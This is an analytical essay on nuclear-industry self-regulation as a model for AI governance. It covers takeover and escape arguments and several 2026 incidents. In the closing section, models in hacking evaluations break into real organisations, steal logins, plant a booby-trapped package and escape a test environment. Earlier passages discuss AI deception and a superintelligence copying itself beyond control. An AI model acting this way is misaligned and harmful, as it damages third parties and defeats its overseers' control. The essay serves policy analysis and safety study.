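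INPO argues that secrecy lets plant staff speak freely to its inspectors. But secrecy also keeps people who live near a badly run plant from learning its grade. A review the industry commissioned in 1985 recommended naming both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. The industry accepted all the review's recommendations except that one.

A bad operator faces financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The utilities insure their plants against damage and lost production through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its staff visit INPO to look at the plants' grades, and plants with good grades pay less for insurance. As of 2011, no utility had tried to leave INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and it would probably lose its coverage.

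The NRC is the last resort. INPO meets with it four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. The most famous case is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems from December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly blunt letters, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan to restart it, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

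According to the oil spill commission, the industry learned from Peach Bottom that INPO had real power. But INPO's success there came almost nine years after it was founded, and the government had ordered the plant closed.

### Sharing the cost of an accident

American law also makes reactor operators share the cost of one another's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what they have to pay the public after a nuclear accident. Each operator buys private insurance, currently up to $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, every other reactor operator in the country must contribute, so a well-run utility could owe a large sum because of another operator's negligence.

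This should give every operator another reason to care about the others' safety, but it evidently wasn't enough on its own. Neither insurance nor direct regulation prevented Three Mile Island, as Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. The cap also weakens the incentive, since operators don't pay for damage above it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap limits compensation without reducing the harm. They still see the act as a possible model for AI, because a government could offer limited liability to developers that met demanding safety standards.

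After Chernobyl, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), for much the same reasons as in 1979, though this time the accident had happened in another country. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, says in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that the global system now helps review nearly every reactor. However, no world regulator backs WANO, and peer review did not get Tokyo Electric Power, a WANO member and the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, to raise its defences against a tsunami.

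### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors ran better after 1979. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the share of their maximum output that plants could supply rose by nearly 20 percentage points between 1980 and 1997, to 81.6 per cent. A typical reactor once had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, but by around 2010 it had roughly one every three years.

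It is much harder to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every American utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises these regulations and their enforcement, and credits any safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to find faults in individual plants. The utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, because they lose revenue when a reactor is idle.

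In 1998 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a model to try to isolate INPO's contribution. They found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The research was probably Khan's master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (1998). Khan simulated on a computer how information about problems and good practice moved through the industry, and connected the simulation to an existing model of a single utility to estimate how a utility's performance changed as it learned from others.

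That supports the idea that sharing experience can make plants more reliable, but the simulation's results depend on its author's assumptions about how fast utilities learn, and they don't measure what would have happened without INPO. Shutdowns and output are also only indirect signs of safety, and the lack of another meltdown may be partly due to luck.

Near misses are a useful check on the good statistics, and Lyman (2009) considered their frequency alarming. The worst recent one was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, after the NRC had let the owner postpone a shutdown to inspect pipes on top of the reactor vessel. Leaking acid had eaten almost through the vessel's steel. The NRC had placed Davis-Besse in its top performance category shortly before, and more than twenty years of peer inspections had not prevented the damage.

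INPO probably did improve safety. Its methods are sensible, the improvement was large, and the current chair of the NRC told Camacho that INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than the NRC's own. But the improvement came under both INPO and a stricter regulator, so it doesn't show that copying INPO alone would work.

### Proposals for AI

Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), applies Rees's phrase to AI companies, arguing that they are hostages of one another and should act before an accident damages their reputations and lands them in court. His examples of such accidents include the shutdown of an electricity grid and a mass misdiagnosis in a health system.

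Bhardwaj uses the word "hostage" in two ways, though. In Rees's sense, everybody suffers for one company's accident, which gives each company a reason to restrain its rivals. In the other sense, if one company releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards, the rest may feel compelled to follow for fear of falling behind. The utilities of 1979 had a strong fear of shared punishment but little fear of falling behind.

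In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that industry groups had been key to making both safer. They think such groups could also help make AI safer, because the companies have the expertise. The paper also makes recommendations to national regulators. One group it discusses is the Frontier Model Forum, through which AI companies coordinate some of their work on managing risks. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to it. But the Forum has no legal authority, and companies don't have to join.

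In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work inside AI companies and check that the companies understood the risks of their models. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators would see much more than outsiders who test a finished product. They might learn, for example, that managers had overruled engineers who raised a concern. That kind of information rarely got out of the Soviet nuclear industry.

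Victor's *Los Angeles Times* article compares the evaluators' job to INPO's, but objects that the evaluators lack the necessary independence. An INPO inspector on loan from another utility can criticise a plant without worrying about his own employer's reaction, but an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill may have to be more careful. Much will depend on who pays the evaluators, whether they can publish what they find, and whether they can delay a release, and a pledge to give them access doesn't settle any of these questions.

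Later that month, the heads of several large technology companies went further on paper, agreeing at the White House to an accord that commits them to strong internal controls, independent external audits and supervision by their boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, replies that it means little without effective enforcement. The utilities' chief executives had made no legally binding promise to INPO either, but they had to face each other every year with their grades disclosed, and they could lose their insurance.

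Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposes a stronger arrangement borrowed from finance. American stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules. Thomas wants Congress to require the largest AI developers to join a similar body, which could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors.

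He gives the example of a company whose new model scores above a set limit on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The company would have to run further safety tests before releasing the model. If it released the model anyway, the industry body could suspend the model and fine the company. If the body failed to act, the government agency might go to court itself.

This addresses two weaknesses of voluntary schemes well, since companies can't leave and the industry's experts can update the rules faster than Congress can pass laws. An obvious danger is that the biggest companies would write rules to suit themselves. Thomas acknowledges this but argues that they already influence policy through private lobbying, and that public rule-making would at least be easier to watch. Getting the law passed may be the harder problem, because an industry that dislikes regulation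 has little reason to ask for a regulator with powers over its own self-regulatory body.

### When rivals gain from an accident

Most American utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their own area and didn't compete for customers. AI companies do, so an accident at one could affect the others differently than it would have affected utilities.

Suppose an accident at one AI company costs each of the others an amount *s* through lost public trust and new restrictions, but also brings each of them new business worth *g* as customers leave the company that had the accident. The others have a selfish reason to help prevent the accident only if *s* is greater than *g*. For AI companies, *g* could be large, but for the utilities it was close to zero because a household could not switch to the power company in the next state.

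Mutual policing should work best against accidents big enough to discredit every AI company. If an AI agent blacks out a region and the public turns against the whole technology, other companies will wish they had stepped in. A smaller accident, such as a faulty model update that deletes one company's customers' files, may instead please its rivals. But companies learn how to prevent big accidents largely by studying small ones, and a company has good reason to hide its small failures from competitors.

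Competition also makes safety work more expensive. INPO's advice often pays for itself, because a safer plant usually runs for more of the year. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Some AI safety work also pays for itself, because customers don't want unreliable products. But a company that holds back a model for another two months of testing loses two months of sales and perhaps its lead. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that its competitors were "blazing ahead".

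Trade secrets are another obstacle. The oil spill commission heard that oil companies might not want inspectors from rival firms to see their technology, and AI companies have at least as much to hide. In the *Los Angeles Times*, Victor doubts that many AI companies would lend their key employees to an inspection body, but he thinks the body could hire enough other good engineers who worry about AI if it paid them properly.

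Cooperation is still possible. Airlines compete for passengers, but in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, a radio interview from September 2026, Victor describes how people in aviation report their own failures and each other's. Airlines learned early that a crash frightens passengers away from flying in general. They also answer to a powerful regulator, so aviation doesn't show that competitors would report failures this way without one.

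### The regulator in the background

In the KPBS interview, Victor says that when self-regulation has worked, it was almost always because a government was ready to step in. He thinks the biggest risk for AI is that Washington doesn't seem to want to regulate it. An AI company that expects no new rules after an accident has less to fear from its rivals' mistakes.

The oil spill commission reached a similar conclusion from two failures. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Banks such as Bear Stearns failed to see the danger in their mortgage investments, and four years later the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

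The other failure involved electric utilities, the industry that had created INPO. They had opposed regulation of toxic ash from coal-fired power stations, and the government let them manage it under a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also runs nuclear reactors and is a member of INPO. The utilities had not extended mutual inspection from reactors to ash ponds, where neither a strict regulator nor a fearful public demanded it.

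Some critics suspect that AI companies want government involvement out of self-interest. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how fast to release new products. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that talk of catastrophic risk could win the biggest companies an exemption, so that they could stop competing with each other and get protection from Chinese rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies much more to an agreement to slow down than to inspections. Companies can check each other's security and testing without agreeing on release dates or prices. The utilities Rees describes also acted in their own interest, but their inspections were still useful.

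### Companies that stay outside

INPO can oversee every American reactor because nobody can run one in secret or without a licence, and an operator that didn't belong to INPO probably couldn't get insurance. Neither condition holds for AI. A developer can publish an open-weight model without joining any industry body, and people who download the model can change it without the developer's knowledge. Inspecting the developer's offices would not reveal those changes.

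The companies that favour open weights are also numerous and well organised. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) describes a letter supporting open-weight models that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations released in July 2026. More than 270 had signed it by early August. It is hard to imagine such a varied group meeting to hear its members' inspection grades, though signing doesn't mean that a company would refuse inspection. Even the largest developers differ on self-regulation. Victor told KPBS that Anthropic seemed keen on it and Meta much less so.

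He would start with a few big companies working in the United States and expand from there. If most of the danger comes from the most capable models, and only a few companies can build them, such a group could prevent a good deal of harm even with many smaller developers outside it. It would work less well if the outsiders caught up quickly, or if the public blamed the members for an outsider's accident. The members would then be paying for inspections while accidents at companies outside the group could still harm them.

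INPO now has a version of this problem. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a government programme to build new kinds of reactor quickly had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the start-ups come from Silicon Valley, and most companies exploring new reactors have never built one. An adviser to one of the companies, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework, which INPO had developed around much larger plants. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year.

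INPO's supplier programme already had 11 members, and INPO was talking to a dozen other companies. Many of the newcomers have only paper designs and are years away from selling electricity. But the NRC is planning fewer inspections, and its chair has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If some of the new companies stay out of INPO, the regulator will be relying on a safety culture that those companies are not part of.

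Insurers help INPO by using its practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. AI companies would face similar pressure only if their customers or the law required them to buy insurance, and if insurers knew enough about AI to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

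## The case that AI is too different from nuclear power

INPO would be hard to copy for AI companies. Some critics go further and think AI differs from nuclear power in so many ways that the comparison is misleading. Most of them were objecting to comparisons with nuclear weapons or to proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, so their points don't always apply to power stations.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects critics' most common objections. They say that AI is software, serves many purposes, changes quickly, comes mainly from private companies and is hard to inspect, and that people disagree about its risks. Each difference would make a particular lesson from Chernobyl harder to apply.

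### Which lessons the differences block

One obvious lesson of Chernobyl, to put a containment building around every reactor, does not apply to AI. AI is software, and no building can contain a model once somebody has copied its weights.

Backovsky and Bryson reply in *Going Nuclear?* that software is physical too, because models run on chips in data centres, which use a lot of energy and need guarding much as power stations do. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, as it does some nuclear equipment. This is a good answer to the claim that governments have nothing to control, but a weaker one on containment, because controlling chips affects who can build and run large models, not what happens after one goes wrong. Hatz also cites researchers who favour controlling chips but admit that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that publishing a model's weights has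 no direct nuclear parallel.

AI's many uses make it harder to find and correct a dangerous design before anyone operates it. A power reactor has one job, so its designers can list the conditions it must never enter, such as running with too few control rods in the core. The same AI model may write a bank's software and answer a nurse's questions, and behavior that is harmless in one job may be dangerous in the other. Backovsky and Bryson point out that the IAEA also deals with many uses of nuclear technology, including medicine and agriculture. But a hospital's radiotherapy machine and a power reactor are separate machines that can have separate rules.

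The lesson that an industry should study its accidents may apply less well to AI because AI changes so quickly. RBMKs ran for decades, so it was worth spending years investigating an accident at one. If an AI inquiry took six years, as INSAG did to revise its account of Chernobyl, it would probably describe a model that nobody used any more. Its findings about the company might stay useful for longer, just as INSAG's criticism of Soviet safety culture would have been useful even if every RBMK had closed in 1987.

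The weakest of the six objections is that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. The Fukushima plant was privately owned, and regulatory capture still happened there. So the lesson that a safety regulator should not belong to the ministry that designs the reactors can still apply to AI, even though no ministry designs the leading models.

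A more serious difference is that AI models are hard to inspect. An inspector at an AI company can read test results, but cannot look inside the model to work out how it will behave in untested situations. This limits what independent inspection could achieve, but inspectors could still examine how the company deals with its own mistakes, as INPO's teams do at nuclear plants.

Perhaps the simplest lesson of Chernobyl is to act on warnings, but disagreement about the risks of AI makes it hard to apply. Many warnings about AI concern systems that do not exist yet, and a company cannot act on all of them. Still, disagreement is a much weaker excuse for ignoring a demonstrated defect than for ignoring a prediction. People can agree to fix a fault without agreeing on how much harm it has done, which was INSAG's view of the RBMK's control rods.

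On the whole, these differences weaken Chernobyl's engineering lessons more than its lessons about organisations. An article in the Greek newspaper To Vima takes this position. According to the article, AI systems do not fail the way reactors do, but governance that cannot keep up with the technology's scale and complexity poses a similar danger.

### Accidents that society can absorb

People who stress the differences disagree about whether they make AI safer or more dangerous than nuclear power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the optimists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They reject the comparison with nuclear weapons but consider nuclear power "the right analogy" for accidents with AI applications.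 They argue that countries raced to build bombs but not unsafe power stations, because a country that built one would suffer most of the damage itself.

Their reasons for expecting AI accidents to be manageable come in several steps:

- AI does harm mainly when people put it to use, not when researchers develop it.
- Organisations are slow to use AI where mistakes are costly, because they want to see it work in less important jobs first.
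- Companies with unsafe products tend to lose customers or their licences, and regulators can deal with the cases that the market misses.
- Engineers have many ways to limit the damage from a faulty system.

If all of this is right, accidents should usually be small enough to learn from.

The claim that harm comes mainly from use is plausible for most products, but it would be wrong if a model did serious damage while its developer was still testing it. To argue that AI spreads slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on their earlier survey of about 50 applications that make decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether they will commit a crime. Most of these applications used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

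They also discuss a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the health software company Epic. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the failure to illustrate why organisations are cautious with complicated models. But the hospitals in this case were not cautious enough, since they were already using the tool when the fault was discovered.

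Their evidence on incentives comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. They accept that the market does not always reward caution. Social media companies have suffered much less for the harm people blame on them, partly because it is hard to prove what caused it. A hidden defect may also cost a company nothing for years. The defect in the RBMK's control rods did not drive away any customers before April 1986, and limiting how far operators could withdraw the rods would have reduced the plants' output.

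The last step, limiting the damage, is where AI looks most different from a reactor. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system access only to what it needs, stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and making its actions reversible. A company can often restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody could undo the release of fallout from Chernobyl. This advantage does not help when an AI system gives a patient the wrong drug or publishes someone's secrets.

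Narayanan and Kapoor expect some accidents, so they want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the early internet as a model. Computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Software companies responded by improving their products, issuing fixes faster and paying people to report weaknesses, and governments did not restrict access to computers. They would like schools, hospitals and power grids to get the same kind of help against attacks that use AI.

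Protection against AI misuse resembles defence in depth, with most of the barriers outside the AI system. If a model writes a convincing fraudulent email, for example, the recipient's email filter may still catch it. The model is poorly placed to stop the fraud because it may not have enough context to distinguish a scam from an advertisement.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to restricting who can have powerful AI. They argue that restrictions on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay the spread of powerful AI only briefly. Backovsky and Bryson's point about chips partly answers this, but the fewer chips it takes to match last year's best model, the weaker that answer is.

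The best objection to the whole argument is that a slow start is weak evidence about what comes later. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Narayanan and Kapoor responded in 2026, worries about abilities in new models that their developers did not expect. Resilience is a reasonable answer to unexpected dangers, since a hospital with good backups can recover from many kinds of attack. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government has done little to build it. If nobody funds these defences, society will be unprepared for an AI accident, as Tokyo Electric Power was for the tsunami that came over its sea wall.

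They also name several ways their optimism could prove wrong. Competition might be fiercer than in other industries. One company's agent might control so many devices that a single fault destroyed data almost everywhere. Or an agent might escape from a little-known user and copy itself. They call this last kind of catastrophe "speculative", meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could help settle the question. Their claim that poor regulation mostly hurts the country responsible is doubtful even for nuclear power, because Chernobyl's fallout spread beyond the Soviet Union.

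### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider an escaped AI the central danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with today's methods would kill everyone. They discuss Chernobyl and other engineering disasters but think AI is a harder problem than any of them.

They start with how little anyone understands AI models. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book, makes this point using the reactor Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. The reactor was a pile of about 45,000 graphite blocks with uranium among them, inside a rubber cube. It had no containment building, and one of its control rods was a wooden plank with a sheet of cadmium nailed to it. On 2 December, Fermi announced that pulling the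 rod out another twelve inches would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. The radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, reaching about 16,000 times its starting level, and Fermi shut the pile down.

Yudkowsky and Soares think Fermi's experiment ended safely because he knew how the chain reaction worked and how little further he could go before it ran out of control. Rules and inspectors would not have helped a team without this knowledge. They call safety measures that aren't based on understanding "safety theater", and say that nobody can model an AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model his pile.

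Chernobyl complicates this lesson. The RBMK's designers knew about the flaw in its control rods, but the operators did not. Safety required both an understanding of the reactor and an organisation that passed it on to the operators. Passing it on was much easier for Fermi, because he understood the pile and was in the room giving the orders.

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers can test alignment methods only on AI systems too weak to take control, and that those methods must then work on a superintelligence without any thorough test in the conditions that matter. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot test in its real environment and often cannot repair.

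The final step is that the first failure would be permanent. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains one way this might happen. A misaligned superintelligence could break out of its developer's computers and spread across the internet like a virus, after which nobody could unplug it.

This would rule out the usual lesson of industrial accidents, which is to find out what went wrong and do better next time, as Soviet engineers did when they repaired the other RBMKs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, accidents with weaker AI systems might frighten people into stopping, but could not show that an alignment method would work on a superintelligence.

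Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the step about testing with the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They accept that an AI might behave well only until it had enough power to do otherwise, and that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. But they regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help catch it.

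The history of the RBMK supports Yudkowsky and Soares on this point. Its operators had learned little from years of ordinary running about how the control rods would behave on the night of the test. Similarly, an AI system could pass many trials and still fail in conditions its developers had never created, even if it had no intention of deceiving them.

But the same history does not support the claim that an AI failure would be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that Fermi's experiment could not have destroyed the human species, and that if he had been wrong, America might now have a "Chicago Exclusion Zone". Nuclear history can show that experts are sometimes surprised, as American bomb designers were when the Castle Bravo test was three times as powerful as they had predicted. The claim that an AI would be able to escape, survive every attempt to stop it and then kill everyone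 needs evidence about AI.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that the book's thesis depends on open questions. Others complain that no experiment could prove it wrong. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* cites a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nature is sometimes unfair, and that engineers cannot always test in the environment that counts. That is true, and it explains why evidence is hard to get, but it is not evidence for their thesis. It would help if they could say which results from weaker systems should make us more or less worried.

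The two pairs of writers also draw opposite conclusions from the disagreement among experts. Narayanan and Kapoor take this to mean that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of catastrophe, so governments should prefer policies that do some good whoever is right. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine scientists arguing about how many more uranium bricks would make a pile explode, and conclude that people should stop adding bricks if the scientists cannot agree. This argument is persuasive if we already have good reason to think that there is a threshold, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

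### What an analogy can prove

Even these critics use nuclear examples when the examples support their arguments, which suggests that comparing very different technologies can be useful. Hatz, of Uppsala University, makes a general case for such comparisons. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that drew on nuclear history, theory or institutions to make recommendations about AI. She screened the results by title, abstract and introduction, followed up their references, and ended up with 43 works.

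She sorts them into four areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology, such as attempts to keep research on the atomic bomb secret
- international security, including whether rival countries could deter each other from seizing control through AI
- international institutions and agreements, such as an IAEA for AI
- domestic safety regulation, including licensing, liability and the reporting of accidents

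Only the last of these draws much on the safety of power reactors. Hatz describes it as relatively new and quite optimistic. One proposal she reviews would require AI developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit, as nuclear operators must. Another would have companies decide in advance which events they must report.

Her main finding is that writers use the nuclear comparison for several purposes that do not require the technologies to be closely alike. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence, to describe a new situation. They use it to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear activity under international control. They also use it to identify what will not work, since it is useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

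Differences between nuclear power and AI can be informative, so a long list of them does not end the discussion. The proposal for risk limits is an example. Regulators can ask a nuclear operator to show that a reactor meets such a limit because engineers have ways of calculating how the reactor will behave. AI developers have nothing as reliable. A regulator who noticed this difference would know to pay for better measurements before copying the rule, since the resulting reports might otherwise prove very little.

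Hatz's evidence doesn't show that the lessons in the 43 works are correct, though. She included only works that used nuclear experience to make recommendations, so nearly all the writers already thought the comparison was worth making. She describes how they use the comparison but doesn't examine whether anyone who followed their advice had fewer accidents. She also repeats some of their warnings, including that there is only one nuclear history and nobody can rerun it with different decisions.

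Her defence also gives little help to anyone who wants to copy a nuclear policy outright. The conditions that made the policy work would have to exist in AI too, and a general argument for analogies cannot establish that they do. Predicting how often AI accidents will happen is harder still. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar past events, such as the car accidents that insurers use to set prices, or an accurate model of the process. Reactor accidents can teach us about ignored warnings, but they do not provide such a record for AI.

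## How many independent developers there are, and what that does to the odds

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that an AI company will have a serious accident this year, but we can work out how the total risk changes as more companies build powerful models. The risk grows quickly if the companies fail independently, but is harder to calculate if they share suppliers and methods, or if competition makes each of them less careful.

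### What to count

The handful of companies at the AI frontier design models, so their closest nuclear counterparts are the companies that design reactors, not the hundreds of reactors in the world. A bank that uses OpenAI's model is more like a utility, and each system the bank sets up is more like a single reactor.

In January 2026 the IAEA counted 415 reactors operating in 31 countries, including 94 in the United States, 58 in China and 57 in France. Another 23, most of them in Japan, had suspended operation, which probably explains why the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today* gives a total of about 440. Far fewer organisations run these reactors. In 2011, the 26 utilities that INPO inspected ran all the American ones, and one company, EDF, runs every power reactor in France. Even fewer organisations design reactors, since many utilities buy the same designs.

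Strictly counted, there are about five frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Including companies that publish strong open-weight models, such as Nvidia and China's Z.ai, might bring the total to around 20, but that is a guess and depends on how far behind the frontier a model can be and still count. No public register lists the organisations that use AI models, and almost any business can buy access to one.

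The gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones is small. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many capability tests. It had earlier estimated three months. The lag may be longer for some dangerous skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that the true gap is almost twice what public tests show.

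Even if the true gap is eight months, the number of organisations with a given capability doesn't stay at five for long. Anyone with enough computing power could soon run a model about as capable as today's best, so the number of frontier developers is the right count only for dangers from the newest models.

### From one developer to many

Let p be the chance that one developer has a serious accident in a given year, and let N be the number of developers. Each developer gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If their accidents are independent, all of them get through safely with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one accident is

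P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 1 per cent chance of an accident in a given year. AI developers have no equivalent of the core-damage rates that engineers have measured for reactors. The chance of at least one accident that year is 4.9 per cent with 5 developers, 18.2 per cent with 20 and 63.4 per cent with 100. While the overall risk is small, it is roughly the number of developers times 1 per cent, so four times as many developers means almost four times the risk. With more developers, the risk grows more slowly because some years would have more than one accident.

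Making developers safer lowers the odds of an accident as well as having fewer developers does. A hundred developers with a 0.05 per cent chance each would be no more likely to have an accident between them than five with a 1 per cent chance each.

Real developers aren't equally careful. Suppose 19 of them each have a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident and the twentieth has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of at least one accident is then 11.7 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from one company. A government would reduce the risk much more by finding that company than by closing several of the others. But governments may not check every model. Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* that the Trump administration told developers it would leave open-weight models out of its planned voluntary safety tests.

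### When one cause reaches several developers

The formula fails if accidents share causes. At Fukushima, one tsunami caused three reactors to melt down within days. Multiplying the small probabilities of each meltdown would have made that seem practically impossible.

Suppose each developer's annual risk is still about 1 per cent, but half of it comes from a single shared cause. Each year there is then a 0.5 per cent chance that this cause makes every developer fail, and each developer also has a separate 0.5 per cent chance of failing on its own. A year passes without an accident only if the shared cause does not occur and all N developers avoid their own failures, so the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.995 × 0.995^N.

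| Developers | Chance of any accident, all risks independent | Chance of any accident, half of the risk shared | Chance that all fail together, half of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.0% | at least 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 10.0% | at least 0.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.7% | at least 0.5% |

A shared weakness makes it less likely that a given year has any accidents, but it doesn't change the expected number. With 20 developers, that is about one accident every five years whether or not they share the weakness. The shared cause makes 20 accidents happen in the same year, which leaves more years with none. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 20 developers fail in one year is 1 in 10^40. With the shared cause it is at least 1 in 200, so a society that could cope with one failed developer at a time might still be in serious trouble.

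The figure of 0.5 per cent depends on the assumption that every developer has an accident when the shared cause appears. If the cause instead appears in 1 per cent of years and gives each developer an even chance of an accident, each developer's risk is the same as before, and the chance of any accident among the 20 is still about 10 per cent. When the shared cause appears, about ten developers have accidents on average. All 20 have accidents in the same year only about once in a hundred million years.

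### The Irregular incidents

AI developers had a failure like this in 2026. Irregular, a company that tests new models' hacking abilities before release, ran an exercise in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the name it had picked for the fictional company turned out to match a real internet domain. The test environment was also connected to the internet by mistake, and in a small fraction of runs the models attacked the real site.

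Four developers disclosed breaches in Irregular's tests:

- On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had broken into three organisations. In the most serious case, a model stole login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) said that one of its models had broken into a real website that it had mistaken for part of the exercise.
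- On 5 August, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for a breach of another company, as CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reported.
- On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) says that it guessed passwords in one case and used login details that it found in public in the other two.

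Irregular says these were all the same issue, but someone counting by company would have recorded them as accidents at four independent developers. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, sensibly concludes that they are better evidence of how companies manage a supplier than of four developers separately losing control of their models.

Irregular's account slightly oversimplifies the problem, though, because it blames a single test scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. In one of them, a model uploaded a booby-trapped program to a public software library, and the program ran on 15 real systems, which a badly chosen company name cannot explain. All three of Anthropic's incidents had the open internet connection in common.

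The list may also be incomplete. In early August, Irregular wouldn't tell Martin whether the same flaw had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's disclosure came six weeks later.

Other incidents that summer had different causes. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, they got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access in its own tests, and models from two developers went beyond what the testers had allowed. OpenAI reports that its model used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public view. So one company's accident can help cause another's, even when the two accidents start separately.

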